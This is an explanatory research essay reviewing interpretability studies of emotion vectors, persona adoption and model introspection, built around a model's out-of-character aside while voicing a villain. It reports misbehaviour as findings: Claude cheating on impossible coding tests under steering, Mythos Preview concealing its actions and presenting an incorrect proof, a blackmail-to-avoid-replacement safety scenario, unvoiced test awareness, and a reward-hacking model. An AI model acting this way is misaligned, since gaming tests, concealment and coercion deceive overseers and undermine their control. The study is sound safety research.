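Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, including "calm", "desperate" and "contemptuous". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

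The researchers then recorded Claude's activations on the stories. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for each emotion. To get an emotion's vector, they subtracted the mean across the different emotions from that emotion's average. The vector therefore contrasts one emotion with the average of many, unlike a persona vector, which contrasts a trait with its absence.

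The raw vectors also captured variation unrelated to emotion. To reduce it, the researchers found the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations and removed those directions from every vector. For example, if neutral text varies mostly along (1, 0) and the raw vector for contempt is (3, 4), the cleaned vector is (0, 4).

Steering showed that the vectors can change what Claude does. In one experiment, Claude had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Claude cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. In one transcript with the vector added, Claude cheated in calm, methodical prose with no visible sign of desperation. An emotion representation can therefore affect a model's behaviour without affecting its tone, so calm writing does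 not rule one out. But the researchers added the vector themselves, so the experiment does not show that Claude carries any such state without steering.

### Which emotion do the vectors track?

In most conversations the user's emotion and the reply's emotion are similar, so it is hard to tell which one a vector measures. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user cheerfully reports having put their entire retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers read the vectors at the punctuation that ends the message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They also averaged the readings over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply.

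Readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector also rose at the colon for all eight messages, whatever emotion the user had expressed. So within a few tokens, the vectors shift from the user's emotion to the emotion of the coming reply. The current-role account predicts this shift for an aside. The shift is weak evidence about any longer-lasting state, because a model about to write a concerned reply has to prepare one, and the sample is only eight messages.

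Other tests showed that the vectors can carry information across neutral words. In one pair of messages, a user says that things in their marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In Claude's early layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed between the two messages mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In late layers, a small difference persisted through the description of the party and became large again at the colon before the reply.

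In another pair, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The larger dose is dangerous, and the "terrified" vector was more active for it in late layers, even on the user's own cheerful words. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as Claude's assessment of the situation, since the user is not frightened. A vector's activity can therefore differ from the emotion a speaker expresses while the speaker is still talking, as it would have to if the model held a lasting stance towards the duke. However, the cases differ because the user's message calls for an alarmed reply, while the duke's fourth sentence only has to be continued with a fifth.

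Another test used 16 texts of the form "Person A is calm but Person B is angry", followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At the second mention of each person, the representation of that person's emotion was weak in early layers and became active in later ones, while the representation of the other person's emotion stayed weak. Claude seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions them again.

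This would complicate any measurement taken during the duke's aside. When the Assistant writes that it does not share the duke's view of the valley people, it mentions the duke, which might reactivate the "contemptuous" vector at that word. A researcher could mistake this for contempt left over from the role, or even for the Assistant's own. The monologue never mentions the Assistant, so the model has no obvious cue to look up the Assistant's emotion there.

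### The present speaker and the other speaker

A model that writes dialogue has to keep at least two speakers' emotions apart. To find out how, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They built separate vectors for the human's and the assistant's emotions, and measured both on the human's turns and the assistant's turns.

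The vector for the human's anger on the human's turns was very similar to the vector for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns. The two vectors for the listener's anger also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the listener's. This resembles the separate slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found for the person a text is currently describing and the person it described before.

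None of these directions was specific to the Assistant. The researchers obtained nearly the same vectors when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the Assistant. They acknowledge that Claude might have Assistant-specific representations that they did not find. Still, if the duke sneers and then the Assistant apologises, both emotions would probably lie along present-speaker directions, and the vectors alone would not identify who was speaking.

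The other-speaker vectors seem to represent a reaction to the other speaker's emotion as well as the emotion itself. When the researchers used the vector for a frightened other speaker to steer Claude's reply to a user's greeting, "Hi, Claude", Claude offered reassurance. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36.

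This suggests one way an aside could arise without a lasting stance. Once the bracket opens, the Assistant becomes the present speaker and the duke may become the other one. The model would then represent his contempt along a direction that also inclines it to respond to that contempt, and distancing itself from him would be a natural response. The Assistant's disapproval would be real in that it shapes the words, but it would have begun only when the bracket opened. The researchers used conversations in which the speakers took separate turns, so nobody has tested this with two voices in a single reply.

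### Looking for an emotion that never reaches the words

The vectors mostly followed whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe for a more lasting emotional state. The probe would have to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, including tokens where the emotion did not affect the text.

The researchers generated five kinds of dialogue covering 15 emotions. Each dialogue began with a preamble stating how one speaker felt, and the kinds differed in what that speaker then did. In one hidden-emotion dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion that would have helped pay medical bills. The preamble says Cameron is desperate but wants to appear calm, and Cameron tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. In the story-writing dialogues, the speaker feels one emotion and writes a story whose characters show another.

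The researchers recorded activations during the speaker's turns and trained a single classifier on all five kinds to identify the emotion from the preamble. They tested it on the held-out 10% of dialogues. Guessing among the 15 emotions would give an accuracy of 0.067.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 0.760 |
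| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Discusses a person who feels something else | 0.826 |

The story-writing result appears to support the lasting-stance account. The classifier could still identify the writer's emotion about three quarters of the time when the writer was describing characters with a different emotion. If the writer corresponds to the Assistant and the character to the duke, this would mean that the Assistant's stance persists while it plays the duke.

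Sofroniew and colleagues did not accept that reading. When they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, it was never more than weakly active, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The lack of emotional content is not decisive, because a probe for unexpressed emotion should sometimes be active on text that shows none. The weak activity is better evidence against the probe, because a collection that large must include many characters whose feelings are clear from the surrounding text.

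The accuracies are another reason for doubt. The classifier did slightly better on hidden emotions than on expressed ones, although expressing an emotion should make it easier to detect. In four of the five kinds of dialogue, the model that generated the lines was given the speaker's emotion, so the wording may contain traces of it. For the neutral topics, the researchers added a preamble to existing emotionally neutral dialogues, so the speaker's lines could not contain such traces, and accuracy was only about half as high.

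Even so, 0.386 is nearly six times chance, so the activations carried some information about the emotion even at tokens whose wording was unrelated to it. But the preamble had named the emotion, and the activations may have retained it as they would any other stated fact, such as the speaker's job. The duke's case has no such preamble, because the user's request does not say how the Assistant feels about him.

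### Emotions that a speaker denies

Sofroniew and colleagues also made a second set of vectors from the dialogues with hidden emotions. They averaged the activations for each hidden emotion, hoping to find the emotion itself. Instead, the "anger" vector from these dialogues was most active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. It had little in common with the anger vector from the stories. When the researchers steered a character with the fear vector from the same dialogues, he insisted that he was not afraid of anything, although someone had threatened to kill him.

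The researchers use the name "emotion deflection" vectors for those that represent an emotion the situation implies but the speaker does not express. If the anger deflection vector represented real inner anger, adding it should have made Claude more likely to blackmail an employee who was about to restrict it. Other emotion vectors had large effects in this scenario, but the deflection vectors had modest or insignificant ones.

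Deflection vectors are active on text similar to an aside that disowns the duke's contempt. If Claude has a deflection vector for contempt, it might therefore be active inside the bracket. This wouldn't show that the Assistant was concealing contempt, because four sentences of contempt followed by a denial would be enough to activate the vector.

### What the search could have missed

Sofroniew and colleagues give two ways a lasting state could exist without their probes finding it. One is that the model encodes the state nonlinearly. For example, contempt might appear in the activations as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and calm as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both emotions average to (0, 0), so the difference between their means is zero, and no single direction separates them. A nonlinear classifier could tell them apart by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign.

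Alternatively, the state might not be present at every token because the model can retrieve it when needed. An attention head computes a "key" and a "value" from each earlier token. It compares a "query" computed from the current token with those keys, and copies the values from the tokens that match best. Cameron's desperation could remain in the keys and values of the preamble, where a probe on Cameron's later words would miss it, until the coworker asked a question that made it relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an Assistant whose emotions seem consistent over a conversation may be activating similar concepts afresh at each step. They also doubt that persistence, though important in human emotion, is the right criterion for a transformer.

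Retrieval fits the tests in which a person's emotion returned on a second mention, and it resembles how the models Steele and colleagues studied looked up an object's colour. But the model needs something to retrieve, and the Assistant's opinion of the duke is not written anywhere before the bracket. The model might have computed one while reading the request, or at the start of its turn, where "disclaimer" and "fictional" were readable in the earlier experiment on role-play. It could then have left the opinion unused until the bracket. Otherwise it must form the opinion when the aside begins. Probing the duke's lines cannot distinguish these cases, because neither requires the opinion to be active there.

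Post-training might also give a model a default mood, which would be lasting in a weaker sense. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model at the colon before the reply. Post-training had raised emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered others such as "playful" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and distressing prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so they depended little on the subject. If this shift persists when Claude plays the duke, Claude's duke may be less spiteful than the base model's. The shift would not reflect Claude's opinion of this duke, because it would apply equally to a duke who was saving the valley.

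### Do the vectors measure emotion at all?

Replications in other models support the claims about how the emotion vectors are arranged more than the claims about what the vectors do. In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors vary most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using a newly generated set of 205,200 stories.

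Some of this arrangement seems to come from the meanings of words. In Gemma, the correlation was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any layer processes it. Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the vectors peaked on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The passages around the peaks were generally relevant to the emotion, so averages over a stretch of text are more trustworthy than single tokens. A spike at the duke's opening bracket would mean little unless the rest of the aside showed the same change.

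Peiris (2026) objects in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may measure situations rather than emotions. People call a situation desperate when they have few options and little time, so a direction built from stories about desperate people will also capture the lack of options. On this view, the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat by making its situation seem hopeless, which would explain why the cheating transcript was so calm.

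Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model attempted an impossible proof, its "desperate" vector rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial approach. Its "satisfied" and "hopeful" vectors rose as it presented the incorrect result. Peiris argues that satisfaction makes little sense when the model has achieved nothing. But people who wrongly think they have solved a problem also feel satisfied, so this episode fits either interpretation.

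The test that Peiris proposes would be more informative. Anthropic examined episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing, and found active features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, but it reported no emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors were flat during these episodes, a model could be hiding something important that the vectors don't detect. Similarly, the Assistant might represent the duke's speech as objectionable material that a user has legitimately requested. A search for lasting emotions would not find this stance, because it has no particular emotion attached.

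A pain always belongs to someone, and having one differs from attributing it to a friend or acting it on stage. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) argues that because the user, the Assistant and fictional characters share the same vectors, these look more like beliefs about how someone feels. The overlap is not conclusive, since human brains probably also reuse some of the same machinery for their own and other people's emotions. Williams also points out that the same vectors were active when Claude expressed sadness in its ordinary voice and when a user asked it to play a sad character, which he takes as some evidence that the unprompted sadness is no more real than the performed kind. Kindness in the bracketed aside would therefore probably look the same in these vectors whether the Assistant was sincere or was itself only another part.

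Sofroniew and colleagues include one monologue that resembles the duke's. A user asked for a speech by a fictional AI that develops goals of its own, such as self-preservation, and the "guilty" vector was active throughout Claude's reply. It was most active where the character admits that it has stopped simply carrying out its purpose and is "strategizing around it". The researchers suggest that these representations may respond to the ethical weight of a text even when it is fiction.

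This is a single transcript, and the researchers selected such examples from those on which the vectors were most active. The character is also confessing, so the guilt may be the character's. The duke would be a better test because he is proud of the flood. If the "guilty" vector were active while he boasted about it, the guilt would be very unlikely to be his, although it might still be only what any reader associates with drowning a valley.

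## Does an out-of-character aside reflect more than its own wording?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to record a model's activations before, during and after an aside. In the nearest experiments, Lampinen and colleagues measured a model's activations after it had criticised its own performance at the user's request, and Danilov and colleagues produced commentary by amplifying features. Neither followed a model that left a role unprompted in the middle of a reply and then returned to it.

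Danilov and colleagues found a hint that a reply can sound like the Assistant while the model's internal state resembles role-play. In the emotional conversations that raised Llama-3.1-8B's feature for Immersive Simulation Mode, the replies generally became theatrical. But in the conversations that began with three of the 12 openings, the model kept repeating safety refusals. Danilov and colleagues suggest that refusal mechanisms can hide the mode, although their averages don't show how active the feature was in those three conversations.

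The features that, when amplified, make Gemma comment on its performance would also predict asides poorly. One of them was active on every request for a story and almost nowhere else, although users had asked only for a story.

### Asking a model to step out of character

The most direct way to study stepping out of character is to prompt a model to do it. Personascope (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 tests of how deeply a model adopts a persona, includes a test of this kind. Its prompt begins "Please step out of any character you may have been playing" and includes a question about who the model is. A judge model scores the reply 1 if it stays in persona, and 0 if it is a refusal or contains an admission of being an AI or of role-playing. This test and others on identity give an adoption depth between 0 and 1. A separate score, value drift, measures how far the persona changes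 the model's answers on harm and values.

Berczi and colleagues turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort in four ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with a tag that activates the persona | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with in-context examples dropped the character and refused, while the version with the system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice. This refusal resembles the duke's aside more closely than the identity test does, because nobody had asked the model to leave the role.

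A high adoption depth doesn't show that the Assistant is gone. The system prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer all later questions in character, so a model that stays Voldemort when the user asks it to stop may be following the earlier instruction over the later one. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", the depth was still 0.85, but the value drift fell to 0.18. The depth also differed between models given a system prompt for Voldemort, at 0.96 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

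The wording of the question can also determine what a model says about itself out of character. In one test of a fine-tuned persona, a leading request to step out of character produced the answer the researchers were looking for 80% of the time, while an open question never produced it. For personas that needed an activating tag, the share of replies that acknowledged role-playing fell from 95% to 45% when the researchers stopped using leading questions. A user who interrupts the duke to ask whether the model secretly disapproves of him is asking a leading question, and the answer may depend more on the question than on anything the model represented during the speech.

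Personascope measures only behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues measured both behaviour and activations in Llama 3.3 70B. After Open Character Training, their probe gave lower truth scores to modern truths that the persona would reject, and the model denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. The model's answers and internal representations therefore shifted in the same direction. But this is a correlation across many statements, and it does not show whether the model used the representation to produce any one of them.

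### When does a statement report an internal state?

Anyone who has read the user's request could guess that the Assistant will disown the duke, so the model could produce an accurate aside without using any information about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a report introspective. The first, privileged access, is that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot reproduce. The second is that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. The paper illustrates the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. This rule would reliably detect tampering, but it fails the second condition.

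Some apparent successes do not show that a model has privileged access to its own activations. In an earlier study, researchers computed labels from a model's activations, and the model learned to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues matched its accuracy with simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings. They also retrained the probe that defines the task on scrambled labels. The new probe still picked out a direction in the model's activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to any meaning in the text, and the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

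A second set of labels measured how strongly a model's own knowledge counteracted a false statement in the context. Gemma-3-27B predicted one version of these labels with 48% accuracy, while a probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the cue is not in the text. Researchers add the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two open-weight models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

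Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models frequently reported this as an injection, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to detect that something is unusual but not what it is. An aside could arise in the same way. If a monologue became unusually cruel, the model might break off and then produce a suitable reason, without ever having represented a particular objection to the duke.

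A model can also represent more than its output shows. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that signs of detection appeared in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and weakened in the final layers, before the model produced its output. The absence of an aside in a monologue is therefore weak evidence that the model has no view of the duke.

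### Disowning words that the model did not choose

Models sometimes disown words without being told to introspect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but he prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually called it an accident.

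Claude could have reached this verdict by rereading the conversation and judging "bread" an unlikely answer, or by checking what it had been about to say. To distinguish between these explanations, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey also injected a random concept to control for the disturbance itself. Injecting bread after the prefilled word, while Claude was reading the question about it, had no similar effect. The verdict therefore depended partly on Claude's activations from before the word appeared.

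Lindsey's experiment is the best evidence so far that a model's attitude to its own words can depend on an earlier internal state. It applies to the duke only indirectly. The model was inclined to write the duke's lines, so checking its intention should lead it to accept them as its own. In the aside, the model denies only that it agrees with the speech, and the experiment did not test for agreement.

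The effect also failed to appear in a different setting. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B a picture, prefilled its answer to a question about the main object and asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma accepted the answer 97% of the time when it named the right object and rejected it 99% of the time when it named an unrelated one. Even when the researchers injected the unrelated object's concept beforehand, Gemma accepted that object in at most 1.3% of trials.

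I would not read this as a contradiction of Lindsey's result.

The picture task had a correct answer, so Gemma could check each word against the picture, but Lindsey's question had no correct answer. The models also differ. An aside about the duke may be closer to the picture task, because the request clearly makes him a villain and the model can reread his speech to assess it.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt could eliminate reports. Gemma named an injected concept in 34.7% of trials when the prompt asked first what it saw and then whether a thought had been injected. Reversing the order reduced this to zero. Adding a direction at a later layer that favoured "yes" raised correct reports to 38.7% on concepts not used to find the direction, so the concept was still available. Similarly, whether a model voices an objection in an aside may depend on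 the format of the reply as well as on whether the model represents an objection.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

A lasting stance would require the model to represent something that its current words don't express. Models can do this when instructed to. Lindsey told Claude to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the direction for that subject. The match was weaker when he told Claude not to think about the subject, but it was often still above the baseline. In Opus 4.1, the match faded by the final layer, so the model represented the subject without expressing it in words.

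The same difference appears in 14 open-weight models, from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Since even the smallest models show it, the ability probably doesn't depend on any awareness of internal states. The instruction could mark the subject as worth attending to while the model copies the sentence. Prompts that only mention the subject, such as a user's remark that they often think about it, have a much smaller effect.

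Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues obtained a similar result with pictures. Gemma wrote the same sentence in both conditions, "This is a photo of a" followed by the object, while the prompt told it either to imagine or not to think about something else. The match was higher under the instruction to imagine for 95–99% of concepts in the later layers. Since the sentence was the same, the difference cannot come from the words Gemma wrote.

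In these experiments, a model evidently can represent one thing while writing another, which removes one objection to the lasting-stance account. But the model was prompted with the subject and asked to keep it in mind. The user who wants the duke's monologue asks only for that, without asking the model to keep its own opinion in mind while it writes.

### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the properties researchers train it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary text, with no list of properties chosen beforehand. The tool uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts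 the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The tool revealed suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had not voiced. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

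To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as suspicious, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions also counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

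Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no case in which the tool revealed unspoken awareness of role-play. The blackmail test comes closest, because Claude was acting in a fictional scenario that nobody had labelled as fiction. As with a probe, a description of the duke's fourth sentence would support the lasting-stance account only if it mentioned disagreement with him, not just fiction.

Even that would need checking, because the descriptions often contain false details. They are more reliable about themes than specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might add disapproval to its description because disapproval often accompanies a villain's speech. Researchers could test this by comparing the descriptions of the duke's monologue with descriptions of the same text in a document that the model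 only reads.

It is also hard to interpret what the tool's descriptions leave out. In the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. Even at tokens right next to such a remark, the descriptions did not mention the suspicion. The descriptions also depend on which layer they come from. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned those flaws, but descriptions from two thirds of the way through did not.

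### A direct test with four kinds of bracket

A direct test could use Gemma 3 27B, since researchers have already built truth probes, a preference vector and a natural language autoencoder for it. They would begin by collecting many replies in which the model breaks off a villain's speech unprompted, then compare those asides with three other kinds of bracket:

| Text in the bracket | Speaker | Purpose |
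|---|---|---|
| The model's own aside | The Assistant, unprompted | Provides the shift that needs explaining |
| The same words | An AI in the story that runs the duke's sluices | Shows how much of the shift occurs when a character says them |
| A scripted aside that the researchers insert | The Assistant, through prefilling | Shows whether the shift requires an earlier inclination to step out |
| A note on how sluice gates work | The Assistant, at the user's request | Shows the effect of a bracket and plain prose without any disapproval |

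The AI character should appear in the story in both versions that share the same words, because otherwise its presence alone could explain a difference between them. One sentence in the user's request could change the speaker, by stating either that the character speaks all the bracketed lines or that it never speaks in brackets.

The scripted aside needs to differ from what the model would have written at that point, because inserting the model's own aside, word for word and in its original place, would reproduce the same activations. The researchers could take an aside from one reply and insert it into another, at a point where the model had given an opening bracket a very low probability.

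Words such as "contempt" and "milder" would affect a probe directly, so the researchers should measure activations on neutral words that are the same in every passage. They could add the sentence "The river is high this morning" to the duke's speech before the bracket, to the bracket itself and to his lines afterwards, then run the model over the edited transcript. Activations on this sentence would still carry information from the surrounding text, so the comparison between speakers is also necessary.

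The probe should measure the Assistant's disapproval, not just whether the Assistant is speaking. Researchers could collect speeches by many other characters and ask the Assistant, in separate conversations, how strongly it objects to each speaker's plan. They would then train the probe to predict those answers from activations on the characters' lines, and check that it predicts them better than a text encoder given the same lines.

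One way to check the probe is to adapt the instructions to think about aquariums. In some runs, the prompt would tell the model to keep its disagreement with the duke in mind while writing his speech. If the probe missed the disagreement even then, its failure to find any in an ordinary monologue would be very weak evidence that there was none.

### What different results would mean

All the numbers in this example are invented. A positive score means that the probe detects disapproval of the speaker's plan, and a negative score means that it does not. On the neutral sentence, the average scores are:

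- −2.0 in the duke's speech before the bracket
- +1.0 in the model's own aside
- +0.8 when the AI character says the same words
- −1.9 after the duke resumes

The score rises by 3.0 (from −2.0 to 1.0) in the model's own aside and by 2.8 (from −2.0 to 0.8) when the character speaks. The wording therefore accounts for 2.8 of the 3.0, or 93%, and only 0.2 depends on whether the speaker is the Assistant. After the bracket, the score is 0.1 above where it started, so almost none of the rise persists.

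The remaining 0.2 may be noise, depending on how much the scores vary. If the difference between the two speakers has a standard deviation of 1.0 across 100 matched pairs of replies, its standard error is 1.0 / √100 = 0.1. The 0.2 is then two standard errors from zero, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be 0.05, and the same difference would be much stronger evidence because it would be four standard errors from zero.

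The 2.8 may not be due to wording alone, because an AI character who sincerely objects to the flood shares more with the Assistant than its words. The probe may be detecting disapproval from whoever is speaking. Scoring the duke's insincere bracket, in which he says the same words to trick his prisoners, would distinguish these possibilities. If the score were also about +0.8, the words alone would be enough to produce it. If it stayed near −2.0, the probe would be detecting a sincere speaker's disapproval, and the result would fit a version of the current-role account in which the Assistant and the AI character count as similar roles.

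Other results would support different accounts:

| Before | Model's own aside | Same words from the AI character | After | Account supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −1.9 | Wording |
| −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −1.9 | Current-role |
| −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.5 | Current-role, with a trace that may come from rereading the aside |
| +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.7 | Lasting-stance, if replies without an aside also score about +0.7 |

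The score of +0.7 in the last row, measured during the duke's speech, could reflect any reader's reaction to a plan to drown a valley. To test this, the researchers could have the model read the same speech in a document written by someone else. Only a higher score when the model performs the speech than when it reads the speech would point to a stance that accompanies the performance, rather than just an understanding of the duke's plan.

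The other two brackets would help explain a large shift. If the note on sluice gates scored −1.4, the bracket, the plain prose and the Assistant's return would together account for 0.6 of the 3.0. If the scripted aside scored +1.0, that would show the model needn't have been inclined to step out of character beforehand. A much lower score would suggest that something in the model's earlier state contributes to the shift, as Lindsey found when he changed whether Claude accepted a prefilled word.

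### Predicting, causing and deleting the aside

If the model's stance is present before the opening bracket, earlier activations might predict an aside. This is hard to test on single replies because sampling is random. When the model gives an opening bracket a probability of 5%, about one reply in 20 will contain an aside at that point, and no activation could predict which one. The researchers could instead stop each reply after the duke's second sentence, generate 100 continuations and count how many contain an aside. They could then test whether a probe predicts this share for requests it had not seen in training.

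Singh and colleagues' results show why the probe must be compared with a predictor that sees only the text. A second language model would read the same two sentences and the request, and try to predict the same share. Everything in the activations comes from the text, so an ideal predictor given only that text could always match the probe. If the probe did better than the second model, that would show only that the first model had computed something the second had not. The difference might be disagreement with the duke, but it might also be a guess that the user is a child, which would make an aside more likely for a different reason.

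Steering would test whether the disapproval direction affects asides. The researchers would add it to the activations during the duke's lines and count how often the model breaks off, then do the same with random directions of the same size. In Danilov and colleagues' experiments, random directions never made Gemma-3-4B comment on its performance, so this control should be informative.

An increase could still be misleading, because a steered model may break character to remark that its text has become strange. The researchers would need to check that the additional asides object to the duke's plan. Subtracting the direction would be more informative. If unprompted asides then became rarer while the model still wrote the notes users asked for, the direction would probably be part of what normally produces the asides.

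Removing the aside would show whether the raised score in the duke's later lines, −0.5 in the third row of the table, depends on it. The researchers would remove only the bracketed aside from the transcript and run the model again. If the score fell to −1.9, the model had been using the aside while it wrote the duke. If it stayed at −0.5, the cause would lie in the remaining text, most likely the duke's later speech, which the model may have made milder after stepping out of character. Replacing those lines with the duke's closing lines from a reply that never contained an aside would test this.
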